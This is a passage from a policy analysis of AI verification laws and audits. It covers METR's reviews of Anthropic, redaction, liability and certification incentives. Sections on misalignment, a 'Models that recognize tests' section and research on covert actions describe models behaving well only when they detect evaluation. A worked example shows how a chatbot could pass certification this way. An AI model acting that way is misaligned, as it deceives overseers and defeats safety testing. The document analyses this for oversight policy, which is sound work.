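The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove only what is reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security or personal privacy. In the public version, it must describe the kind of material it removed and justify each omission.

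Readers who suspect that a developer has hidden too much of a report can't challenge it themselves. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can start a review, in which the Under Secretary may read the original in private and has 30 days to decide. Freedom of information requests won't help readers either, because the bill exempts the reports. The developer also publishes the summary, but the bill's specific ban on misleading statements by developers covers the filing to the government, not the summary. A developer might therefore go unpunished for publishing a reassuring summary of a worrying report, although readers could compare the summary with the parts of the report left public.

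A recent voluntary assessment suggests how much of a verification report might remain after redaction. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of this information would probably also count as trade secrets under the FRONTIER Act, so the public might not see any more than it does now. But federal officials could read the full report, whereas at present everyone outside the company has to trust METR.

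Some assessments lose less to redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since competitors would gain more from knowing how quickly Anthropic's models are improving its research than from learning how it supervises its agents.

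### When the model changes

A certificate for a particular model goes out of date when the model changes. Connecticut's pilot therefore requires verifiers to have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data or intended use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier instead assesses the developer's whole approach to risk, so a new model doesn't cancel the last assessment. But the verifier has to report if the new model makes an earlier favorable finding wrong.

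The federal verifier wouldn't have to examine a new model before its release. The developer must publish its own assessment of catastrophic risk by then, but the verifier might not study the model closely until its next report. The Under Secretary could order an earlier review after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights.

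Each rule omits changes that the other covers, and a good rule would cover both kinds. Suppose a companion chatbot gains a long-term memory, so it can bring up a teenager's painful experience months later. Its training data and intended use stay the same, so Connecticut's rule might not apply, but the federal definition covers new features. If the company instead retrained the chatbot on millions of new conversations and deployed it exactly as before, that would clearly trigger Connecticut's procedure, but it might not meet the federal definition unless officials treated the result as a new model.

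Frequent updates make either rule hard to apply. A developer that updates its model every three weeks would release eight or nine versions between six-monthly reports. If a full assessment took six weeks, the developer would have released two more versions by the time the verifier finished. No certificate would be current if the state treated every update as material, but verifiers would probably do very few reassessments if developers could decide which updates were material.

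METR's experience suggests the delay could be longer than this. Its assessment of the four companies covered the month to March 16, 2026, and METR published it on May 19, nine weeks later. Its reviews of Anthropic's claims about the models the company had in mid-July appeared on October 20 and November 5, about fourteen and sixteen weeks later. METR had to wait for Anthropic to write its own August report first, so a verifier with permanent access should be faster, but it still couldn't thoroughly assess every update.

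A more practical approach would be to run a quick set of automated tests on every update and save the full assessment for large changes. In the self-harm example, software could simulate thousands of conversations overnight and grade most of the replies, and clinicians could check a sample. The verifier should compare each update with the last version it fully assessed rather than with the previous update. If ten successive updates each raised the failure rate by 10%, no single increase would look alarming, but the chatbot would end up failing about 2.6 times as often.

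For frontier developers, there is also a good case for assessing the company instead of each model. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a company much more promising for misalignment risks than the current practice of assessing one model at its public release. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A misaligned model could do damage while working inside the company, before it is released and assessed.

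### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available evidence of what a frontier verifier could establish today. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It gave four reasons: the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities; the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm; it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects everything a model does; and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage from any other misalignment.

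METR gave its assessment of that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, none of them to its conclusions.

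METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because it found Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards convincing. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that the methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic included only in the internal version of the report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

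METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself, because it affects whether the conclusion will hold for later models. Safeguards that work on one model may also keep the next one safe, but the argument that a model isn't capable enough to do much harm weakens with each more capable model. METR's conclusion was about the models Anthropic had in July and is not an endorsement of how Anthropic would handle stronger ones.

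The same pattern appears in METR's other reviews. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found some of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that there was little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. It found the company's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

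A pass-or-fail certificate would have recorded four passes and left out the most useful findings. The FRONTIER Act would do better because the verifier must list weaknesses in its report as well as judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. But the bill doesn't require the verifier to state how confident it is in that judgment, or whether the judgment depends on the model's limited abilities. The Under Secretary could require both when setting the minimum requirements for assessments.

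More access would probably have made METR somewhat more certain. METR says the depth of its access during the spring assessment of four companies let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, well beyond what METR had for its misalignment review.

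But access doesn't help with questions that even the developer can't answer. METR had extensive access for its November work on AI-accelerated research, and found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about what it meant as a whole. Even if a law makes a developer share everything it knows, the verifier may still be unable to tell whether the next model will be dangerous.

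### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave well in a test because it can tell it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In its August report, Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its case and says it "may be more prevalent than we believe".

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Companies have since replaced those models, and there is little reason to expect the newer ones to be worse at this.

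There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they found that models acted covertly less often when they realized they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

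A chatbot that recognizes simulated conversations could be certified even if it misses the safety target. In the earlier self-harm test, the target is at most one failure in 1,000 conversations, and a chatbot passes if it fails in no more than 12 of 20,000. A chatbot that fails once in 500 conversations, twice the target rate, would fail about 40 times in the test, so the verifier would almost certainly reject it. If it recognized 80% of the simulated conversations and never failed in those, we would expect only 8 failures, and it would pass about 94% of the time.

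Adding more test conversations would reduce the role of luck, but the chatbot would recognize most of them as tests too, so the verifier would only become more confident in the wrong answer. More realistic tests would help, especially if the verifier built them from real conversations. Records of real use would help most because there is no test for the chatbot to recognize. The FRONTIER Act's broad right to records could therefore be more valuable than its right to run tests, at least for failures that happen often enough to appear in the records.

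Measuring what a model can do is also becoming harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on public models. This is a particular problem when a verifier's favorable finding depends on what the model can't do. If every model gets nearly full marks on the hardest available test, the verifier can't tell how much more any of them can do.

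### Whether certification would outrun the science

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, supports outside assessment in principle because it can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in people with different expertise. But CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know as "notoriously difficult". It is also hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings, and experts disagree about the main risks and how they would arise. CDT also wants careful regulatory design.

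The self-harm chatbot comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions. People agree that encouraging a teenager to self-harm is bad, the company has records of real conversations, and clinicians can judge the replies. Verifiers of frontier models have much less to work with. They may not know how a model would cause a catastrophe, let alone which test would predict it.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risk of losing control of AI, thinks the current enthusiasm for verifying and auditing is premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make structured, standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well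 on those tests. Cotra still considers verification a valuable role for outside groups.

If Cotra is right, a certificate for a frontier model could do harm, because officials, customers and courts might take it as evidence of safety when it mostly recorded an expert's best guess. METR avoided this in its October review by stating plainly how weak the evidence was, but a buyer who saw only a certificate wouldn't know how weak it was.

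The supporters' best reply is that paying customers would speed up the science. Clark and Hadfield expected a market for oversight to attract investment and talent, and Fathom makes a similar argument about measuring emotional dependence. Good methods could also take a long time to develop if nobody had to buy them. A law would also provide access that money alone can't. Researchers outside the companies rarely see the internal models, monitoring logs and near misses they would need to develop better tests.

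This reply is strongest where verifiers can discover their mistakes. If certified chatbots keep encouraging self-harm in real conversations, a verifier with a better test can prove this and win customers. For catastrophes, a developer choosing between two verifiers can compare their prices, their speed and how much trouble they cause, but can hardly compare their accuracy. Competition might then make assessments faster and cheaper but no more reliable.

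Secrecy could also slow the science. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment, and verification under the July text would leave much of that judgment hidden. The bill allows trade secrets to stay out of the public version without specifying whose, so a verifier might hide its own methods from competitors who could find mistakes in them. Verifiers have good reason to hide particular test questions, since developers could train on them, but that doesn't justify hiding how a test works or how often it gives the wrong answer. The Under Secretary could require verifiers to publish both.

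## Why a developer would opt in

Developers don't have to use California's verifiers or join Connecticut's pilot, so Fathom has to offer them something in return for letting an outsider inspect them. The incentives listed at its February 2026 workshop were market advantage, legal certainty, tort protection and insurance coverage, and in Ohio it has added sales to schools and health-care buyers. Fathom also reports that its panelists acknowledged industry demand for independent assurance is "not yet sufficiently strong", which they blamed mostly on a lack of visibility. But a company that understands verification well could still decide that it costs too much.

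### Customers and public opinion

Fathom describes certification as a "gold standard" seal that would help the most trustworthy products succeed in the market. For that to happen, buyers would have to notice the seal, believe it and change what they buy because of it. Fathom's main evidence that they might do this is its own polling.

According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the IVO model and 17% a negative one. The summary doesn't give the description that respondents read, which matters because few of them are likely to have heard of IVOs before. These figures probably come from the survey behind Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), which interviewed 2,036 people between August 28 and September 4, 2025.

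That survey asked how much people trusted various groups to "ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". Independent experts got 56%, the technology companies developing AI got 50% and federal agencies got 42%. The experts' six-point lead over industry is too small to support Fathom's conclusion that Americans trust them "far more than government or industry". The wording of the question also favored the experts by mentioning "groups representing the public interest".

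Forbes Tate Partners ran another online survey for Fathom from January 29 to February 4, 2026. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), it also had 2,036 respondents. The identical number could be a coincidence or a mistake. Ninety percent said it was important to verify that AI products for children are "safe" before anyone uses them.

This survey also mentioned drawbacks, for instance by asking about verification "even if it slows innovation", according to Fathom's *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails*. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that people split when they had to choose between checking children's products before launch and releasing them faster with monitoring. That split is more relevant than the 90% to a company deciding whether to delay a launch for a verifier.

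Polls by other organizations also find support for outside testing and regulation. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a nationally representative survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project. Asked who should test AI systems before release, 72% of adults chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. These add up to 157%, so many people chose more than one kind of tester, and the result doesn't show that people want private verifiers instead of public ones.

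The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found a bipartisan belief that government has done too little to regulate AI. The research firm SSRS surveyed 1,330 adult citizens for the poll between February 17 and March 20, 2026, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

All of these polls measure people's views as citizens rather than their choices as customers. Someone who wants experts to test chatbots may still choose one because it is free or writes better essays. A more useful study would offer people the same chatbot with and without a seal, at different prices, and record which they choose.

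### Schools, insurers and courts

Organizations that buy for other people are more promising customers. A school district that gives a chatbot to 10,000 children has to defend its choice to parents, and it usually can't test the product itself. Lauren Wilson, a senior director at Fathom, reportedly told an Ohio House committee in March 2026 that schools and health-care purchasers would probably be among the first to favor certified products. The source is an AI-written summary of the hearing, Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026). Her prediction is reasonable, but nobody can check it until certified products are on sale.

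A government could make the reward much more certain by buying only certified products. California's enacted SB 813 doesn't do this. Under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the state must publish a statement that its criteria for verifiers are not an endorsement of any AI system. The seal may arrive before the law's 2028 deadline, because Governor Newsom signed an order on September 18 to speed up the work, as Fathom (2026) announced. Two months later, he released a roadmap for the state's new AI laws, which Fathom says reflects many of its own recommendations.

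Insurers could charge certified developers less. Suppose a developer pays $5 million a year for liability insurance and gets a 10% discount for being certified. The $500,000 saving wouldn't cover a $2 million verification fee. Developers would have a much stronger reason to opt in if insurers refused to cover uncertified ones, at least if they need insurance to win contracts.

Cybersecurity gives some reason for caution. Insurers and large customers have worried about hacking for decades, yet Decker's *Market Incentives* still lists insurance, purchasing requirements and adjustments to liability among the field's "relatively untapped incentives".

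Legal certainty benefits even a developer that is never sued. A company that knows in advance what a court will accept as careful work can budget for it and reassure investors. But a certificate provides this certainty only where the law specifies how courts should treat it, and a company that sells nationwide can face claims in states without such a law.

Protection in court is the most direct reward, and the one lawmakers have found hardest to grant. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* described the 2025 bill's affirmative defense as a way to reward cooperation and early action. Business groups still opposed that version, but mainly because of other parts of the scheme, so a better design might have attracted companies.

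Under the enacted law, a developer can get the small benefit available in court without using an IVO. The provision covers any audit that follows a standard identified under the law, whoever performs it. A developer could therefore hire an ordinary AI auditor and present the result to the judge, so it has little legal reason to pay more for a specially designated auditor.

The largest developers have agreed to outside checks without any of these rewards. Anthropic invited METR to review its risk reports, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire safety auditors by the end of 2026. Reputation and political pressure seem to have motivated them. A small company that makes a companion chatbot isn't under pressure from the White House, so it would need a stronger commercial reason to opt in.

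### When joining pays

A developer that cares only about money should join if

*S* + *G* > *F* + *C*

where *S* is the saving in expected liability, *G* is the commercial gain, *F* is the verifier's fees and *C* is the cost of the fixes the verifier requires. Expected liability is the probability of each possible claim multiplied by what it would cost, added up over all the claims. The commercial gain should count the profit on extra sales, not the whole of the revenue.

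The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars a year.

| Developer | Liability saved | Gain from sales | Fees | Fixes | Net result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | −1 | Stays out |
| Safer | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | +3 | Joins |
| Riskier | 9 | 4 | 2 | 20 | −9 | Stays out |

The safer developer may have fewer claims to avoid, so $3 million could overstate its liability saving. But its sales gain alone covers its fees and fixes, so it would join for any liability saving above zero. The riskier developer would save three times as much in liability but still stays out because its product needs so much work.

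A developer can also make the fixes without getting certified. If a $2 million filter prevents $3 million of claims, a sensible company will install it whether or not it joins, so neither number should affect its decision to join. That decision should depend only on whether the certificate's own benefits, in sales and in court, are worth the fee.

Real developers can't fill in the table with their own numbers yet. The trade groups that opposed AB 1405, California's bill on AI auditors, described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the California State Assembly. Until a developer has seen a verifier's standards, it can't estimate the cost of the fixes, which is the largest number for two of the three companies. A developer might reasonably wait for a competitor to go first.

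Opting in is also harder to justify for small companies, regardless of risk, because testing a chatbot properly costs about the same however few people use it. A start-up with a tenth of the sales might get only a tenth of the rewards, or $700,000 for a typical developer. Bringing in $2 million a year at $10 a month per subscriber would take almost 17,000 extra subscribers, before the cost of serving them.

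### The developers that stay out

In the example, certification attracts the developer that needs it least. Certified products would then cause less harm than uncertified ones, so the scheme could look successful even if it had barely improved safety. Officials evaluating a voluntary program should compare each developer's record before and after it joined, and ask which fixes it made only because a verifier required them.

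The public may lose most from the riskier developer's decision. Suppose its $20 million of fixes would prevent $40 million of harm a year, well above the $22 million total cost. The developer would save only $9 million in liability, because many injured people never sue or can't prove that the chatbot caused the injury. Declining to opt in therefore makes financial sense for the developer, even though it leaves the public worse off.

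Supporters can reply that staying out may become more expensive over time. Once the safer developer has a certificate, schools may start asking its competitors why they don't have one. If the typical developer would now lose $2 million in profit by remaining uncertified, its gain from joining rises from $4 million to $6 million, and it joins. Even if being the only developer without a certificate then costs the riskier developer $6 million, it stays out, because joining would leave it $3 million worse off. But it has lost customers to safer products, which is one of the scheme's aims.

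Economists call this process unraveling, because each company that reveals its quality makes the other companies' silence look worse. The argument is convincing where buyers are few and attentive, as school districts might be, but much less convincing when the users are teenagers choosing a free companion app.

Courts could create similar pressure. If most chatbot companies had passed a test, a jury might wonder why the defendant had never taken it. California's law rules out liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard, which leaves open whether the failure can count alongside other evidence.

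The scheme becomes less voluntary as it succeeds. The Reason Foundation illustrates this with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that grew out of voluntary associations of stockbrokers and now has a central role in regulating them. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to FINRA expelling a brokerage without enough government oversight. An AI verifier couldn't formally expel a developer from the market, but refusing certification could have nearly the same effect if no school or hospital would buy an uncertified product. The developer would then need a way to appeal.

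Larger rewards would also lead more developers to join. The typical developer needs just over $1 million more, while the riskier one needs more than $9 million. If a state's purchasing rules gave every certified company another $10 million in profit, all three would join. The safer developer would collect $10 million for something it was already willing to do, but that might be worth paying to fix the riskier product.

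Taxpayers pay for the larger reward if the state accepts a more expensive product because it is certified. If the reward is stronger protection in court, injured people lose claims they could have won. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This would happen if the riskier developer got protection without making its product much safer.

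A verifier can raise participation by weakening its requirements. If it required only half of the riskier developer's fixes, their cost would fall to $10 million, and the developer would join without a larger reward. A state that judged its program by the number of certificates would count this as a success, even though half the fixes had not been made. States should therefore decide what the fixes have to achieve before they try to raise participation.

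### Take-up of a British scheme

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme has offered several of these rewards since 2014. The government sets basic security requirements, such as prompt software updates, and private bodies certify organizations that meet them. Certification costs the smallest organizations a few hundred pounds. Some central government contracts require a certificate, and smaller British organizations that certify their whole business can get cyber insurance with it.

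Take-up is still low. In the British government's 2024 survey of cyber breaches, about 12% of businesses had heard of the scheme and about 3% said they followed it. The low awareness fits the Fathom panelists' complaint about visibility. But the low take-up also suggests that a government badge, a low price and free insurance aren't enough to make a scheme normal practice, even after ten years.

The 3% figure doesn't predict how many AI developers would opt in. Most British businesses are small and have little reason to think about security certificates, whereas there are few AI developers and their lawyers follow this legislation closely. But AI verification would also cost far more than a few hundred pounds, which would tend to reduce uptake.

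The British government has also reported that certified organizations make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Some of that difference probably comes from real protection, because prompt updates stop common attacks. But organizations that volunteer for a security check are likely to be more careful in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the certificate achieved.

Fathom prefers to compare IVOs with Underwriters Laboratories, the American company whose UL mark appears on many electrical products. UL certification is much more common, but electrical codes and workplace safety rules often require equipment that a recognized laboratory has tested. Manufacturers have a strong reason to volunteer for certification when electricians can't legally install equipment without it.

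### Compulsory verification for the largest developers

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for very large frontier developers, so it doesn't rely on rewards to bring them in. The June discussion draft had applied its requirements to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July text set the revenue threshold for compulsory verification ten times higher, alongside a threshold for AI spending. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says that tying the duties to large investments lets "smaller innovators" avoid unnecessary red tape.

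The decision rule shows why a voluntary scheme is a poor fit for catastrophic risk. Suppose a safeguard would lower a developer's yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $10 billion a year to the public. But if the company is worth $200 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the safeguard is worth only $2 billion a year to its shareholders. If the safeguard cost $5 billion a year, the company would refuse it even though the public would benefit. Larger court awards wouldn't help, because the company couldn't pay them.

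Competition makes this worse, because a developer that delays a model for three months to fix it may lose customers to one that doesn't. This may be one reason Anthropic, which already pays some of the costs of outside evaluation, now wants the law to require it of everyone. In 2024 it asked for a testing regime that industry, government and academia would develop through trial and error.

People with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, wrote that "the frontier needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors technological progress, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The most sensible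 position is Hadfield's, which is to keep voluntary markets for everyday risks and make verification compulsory for catastrophic ones.

Compulsion brings in riskier developers that might not have joined for any affordable reward. It also guarantees verifiers customers, so they can hire specialists before the market is proven. Refusing would make little financial sense. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for one violation that lasts a year. That is about 11% of annual AI spending for a developer that barely meets the threshold.

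But a developer can still refuse to make the fixes under a compulsory scheme, while a certifier in a voluntary one can withhold the certificate until the developer makes them. Compulsion is still worth this drawback for catastrophic risks, because officials can't respond to a danger they don't know about, but it makes the government's other powers much more important.

If no developer joins a voluntary program, its designers learn that the standards are unreasonable or the rewards too small. A compulsory scheme doesn't provide that warning. Companies that have no choice will complain whether the standards are good or bad, so lawmakers will find it harder to tell which complaints are right. Some developers may also share less with a verifier they didn't want, and have lawyers check every answer first.

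The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. A company would have had to accept a verifier, but in exchange it could have planned around one set of rules. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, which removes much of that benefit.

The spending threshold could also become a weakness. A company that spent $9 billion on AI over three years, $1 billion short of the threshold, would not need a verifier, even if its best model were as dangerous as a larger competitor's. The July text lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If dangerous models become cheaper to build, Congress would have to pass another law to cover their developers.

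## What legal protection certification gives

Suppose in 2029 a hospital uses a certified AI agent to update patients' records. The agent confuses two patients with similar names and deletes a penicillin allergy from one woman's record. A nurse gives her penicillin, and she suffers brain damage that costs her $3 million in care and lost wages. Her lawyer discovers that another hospital had reported the same fault to the developer six weeks earlier. Engineers had written a fix, but the developer was saving it for the next scheduled release.

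The certificate would almost certainly have defeated her claim under the March 2025 text of SB 813, but under the law California enacted, a jury could hear about an audit of the agent and still find the developer liable.

### Suing an AI developer

The patient would sue the developer for negligence. She would have to prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss. She would have to show that each is more likely true than not.

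The duty and the loss should be easy to prove. She never dealt with the developer, but about a century ago American courts stopped requiring a contract between a manufacturer and the person its product injures.

Proving carelessness usually takes more work. Courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose releasing the fix early would have cost $100,000, and the fault had a 10% chance of causing an injury this serious before the next release. The expected harm was $300,000, so a sensible company would have released the fix. If nobody had complained earlier, the patient would need experts to explain how careful developers catch such faults, and the developer would hire its own experts to dispute that testimony.

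She also has to show that the agent deleted the allergy and that the nurse would otherwise have chosen another drug. The developer might argue that the nurse should have asked about allergies. But according to the law firm Pillsbury's list of new AI laws, California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars the defense that the agent acted on its own.

The patient would probably sue the hospital too, and the jury could divide the fault between the hospital and the developer. If both were at fault, California law would let her collect all her medical costs and lost wages from either one. Protecting the developer can therefore leave the hospital to pay the full amount.

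She might also claim that the agent was a defective product, and such claims can succeed even against a careful manufacturer. Courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a defective-product claim over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead. A certificate that only shows the developer was careful would help much less against this kind of claim.

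### Five levels of protection

Immunity is the strongest protection, because it bars a claim however careless the developer was. An affirmative defense comes next, followed by a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. If the law only makes a certificate admissible evidence, the jury decides how much it matters. Even if the law gives it no special effect, the developer can offer it under the ordinary rules of evidence, and many judges would admit it.

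The labels "immunity" and "affirmative defense" can be misleading. Dean Ball's proposed immunity covers only misuse by other people, and the hospital used the agent as intended, so the developer probably couldn't claim it. SB 813 originally offered an affirmative defense, which sounds weaker than immunity but would have protected the developer completely in this case.

The March 26 version of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025) gave defendants "an affirmative defense to liability" if an MRO had certified the model or application at the time of the injury. Most affirmative defenses require the defendant to prove something about who was to blame, for example that the injured person knowingly accepted the risk, but this one required only a valid certificate. The sole exception was for intentional misconduct, so a developer that carelessly, perhaps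 recklessly, held back a fix could still use the defense if it didn't mean to hurt anyone.

The defense wasn't limited to developers either. The hospital could have used it, at least against a claim that relying on the agent was careless. Read literally, the text would even have let the MRO defend itself by citing the certificate it had issued.

The date of the injury would also have mattered too much. If the certificate had expired the day before the nurse gave the penicillin, the developer would have lost the whole defense, even though the agent had not changed.

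The rebuttable presumption that replaced this defense in May 2025 gave developers little protection. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the patient could overcome it by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. The other hospital's complaint would probably have been enough. In California, a person who alleges carelessness already has to prove it, so the presumption mostly repeated existing law. To give developers real help, a presumption would have to require stronger proof from the patient, such as "clear and convincing" evidence.

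The successive bill texts on CalMatters show that the version the Senate passed in January 2026 had no presumption, so a certificate would have had no special effect in court.

The enacted law restored a little legal protection. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, "the fact that an audit has been performed" under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text that GovBuddy reproduces. The provision covers anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI, so the hospital could also cite the audit. It applies whatever the auditor found, so the patient could use the audit against the developer if, for instance, the auditor had tested the agent only on patients with very different names.

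Nobody yet knows which audits will count. The August 2026 amendments require the state to identify existing standards rather than develop safety standards itself, a change welcomed by BSA, a software trade group. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes these as "AI safety standards", but the statute doesn't specify whether they must cover the safety of AI systems or could cover only how auditors work. If the patient's injury happened in early 2027, the state might not have identified any standards yet, and the developer would then have to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence.

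The bill Connecticut's Senate passed in April 2026 also treats certification as evidence, but with more conditions. According to the state's Office of Legislative Research, the certificate is admissible only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model, and only for a risk within the verification's state-approved scope. If the verifier had checked the agent for privacy leaks but not for errors in medical records, the jury in the patient's case wouldn't hear about the certificate.

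A developer also loses the benefit if it behaved recklessly, materially misled the verifier or failed to take "any corrective action" the verifier required. The patient would argue that withholding a finished fix was reckless. The judge would probably have to decide this before the jury heard about the certificate, which could mean arguing much of the case twice. The corrective-action rule is easier to apply but could be harsh. A developer that failed to make a minor required change to its user manual could lose the benefit in a case unrelated to the manual.

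These limits could leave a certified developer worse off than one with an ordinary audit. The pilot covers privacy harms, but a developer can't use its certificate when someone sues over a privacy breach alone. A report from an auditor outside the program has no such restriction. The certificate also has no effect when the attorney general or a state agency brings an enforcement case. That is sensible, because otherwise a verifier's mistake could restrict the officials who are supposed to catch it.

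Connecticut backed away from stronger protection, much as California did. The bill originally included a "safe harbor program", but the Senate removed it in the same amendment that added the pilot.

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives gives developers no protection from lawsuits. A developer could show the jury a favorable report from its verifier, but the bill doesn't specify how the court should treat it. The patient's lawyer could also ask for the unredacted report, since the bill exempts these reports from freedom of information requests but not from use in court.

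The July text of the bill should not block the patient's claim, because it preserves generally applicable laws "that do not target artificial intelligence developers", and negligence law applies to everyone. A developer might still argue that it does, because the text bars states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as catastrophic-risk auditing, and the Supreme Court has sometimes treated lawsuits as state "requirements" under similar language in other laws.

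| Text | Protection | Patient's claim against the developer | Patient's claim against the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Affirmative defense | Fails once the developer proves it had a certificate | Probably fails, at least over the use of the agent |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption | Goes ahead once she introduces the earlier complaint | Unaffected |
| SB 813, January 2026 | No special effect | Ordinary rules apply | Ordinary rules apply |
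| SB 813, as enacted | Admissible evidence | The jury weighs the audit if it followed an identified standard | Same as for the developer |
| Connecticut pilot, Senate-passed text | Admissible evidence, with conditions | The jury hears about the certificate if it covers this risk and the developer wasn't reckless | The hospital may be able to cite the certificate |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No special effect | Ordinary rules apply | Ordinary rules apply |

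### Immunity for verifiers

The July federal bill gives verifiers near-total immunity. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by a verifier's "willful misconduct".

The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other products used in public health emergencies. Under that law, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. A verifier that skipped a test for biological weapons risks because it was short of staff wouldn't have committed willful misconduct under this definition, even if the test would have revealed the danger.

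The bill adds further obstacles for people suing a verifier. A verifier that followed the act and the Under Secretary's rules can't have committed willful misconduct "as a matter of law". Injured people also couldn't demand the verifier's internal records until a judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss the case, so they would have to describe what the verifier knew and intended before seeing those records.

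People who lost only property could never sue, even if the developer had bribed the verifier. If a model wrecked an electricity grid, the grid's owner would have no claim against a verifier that had knowingly lied about the model.

Verifiers need some protection from ruinous lawsuits, and victims could still sue the developer, which has far more money and more control over the model. But weaker protection could also have encouraged firms to become verifiers. The bill could have capped the damages a verifier owes at some multiple of its fees, or denied immunity to verifiers that were reckless or dishonest.

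The 2005 law also pairs immunity with a compensation program for people seriously injured by the protected products. The FRONTIER Act copies the immunity but does not create a similar program.

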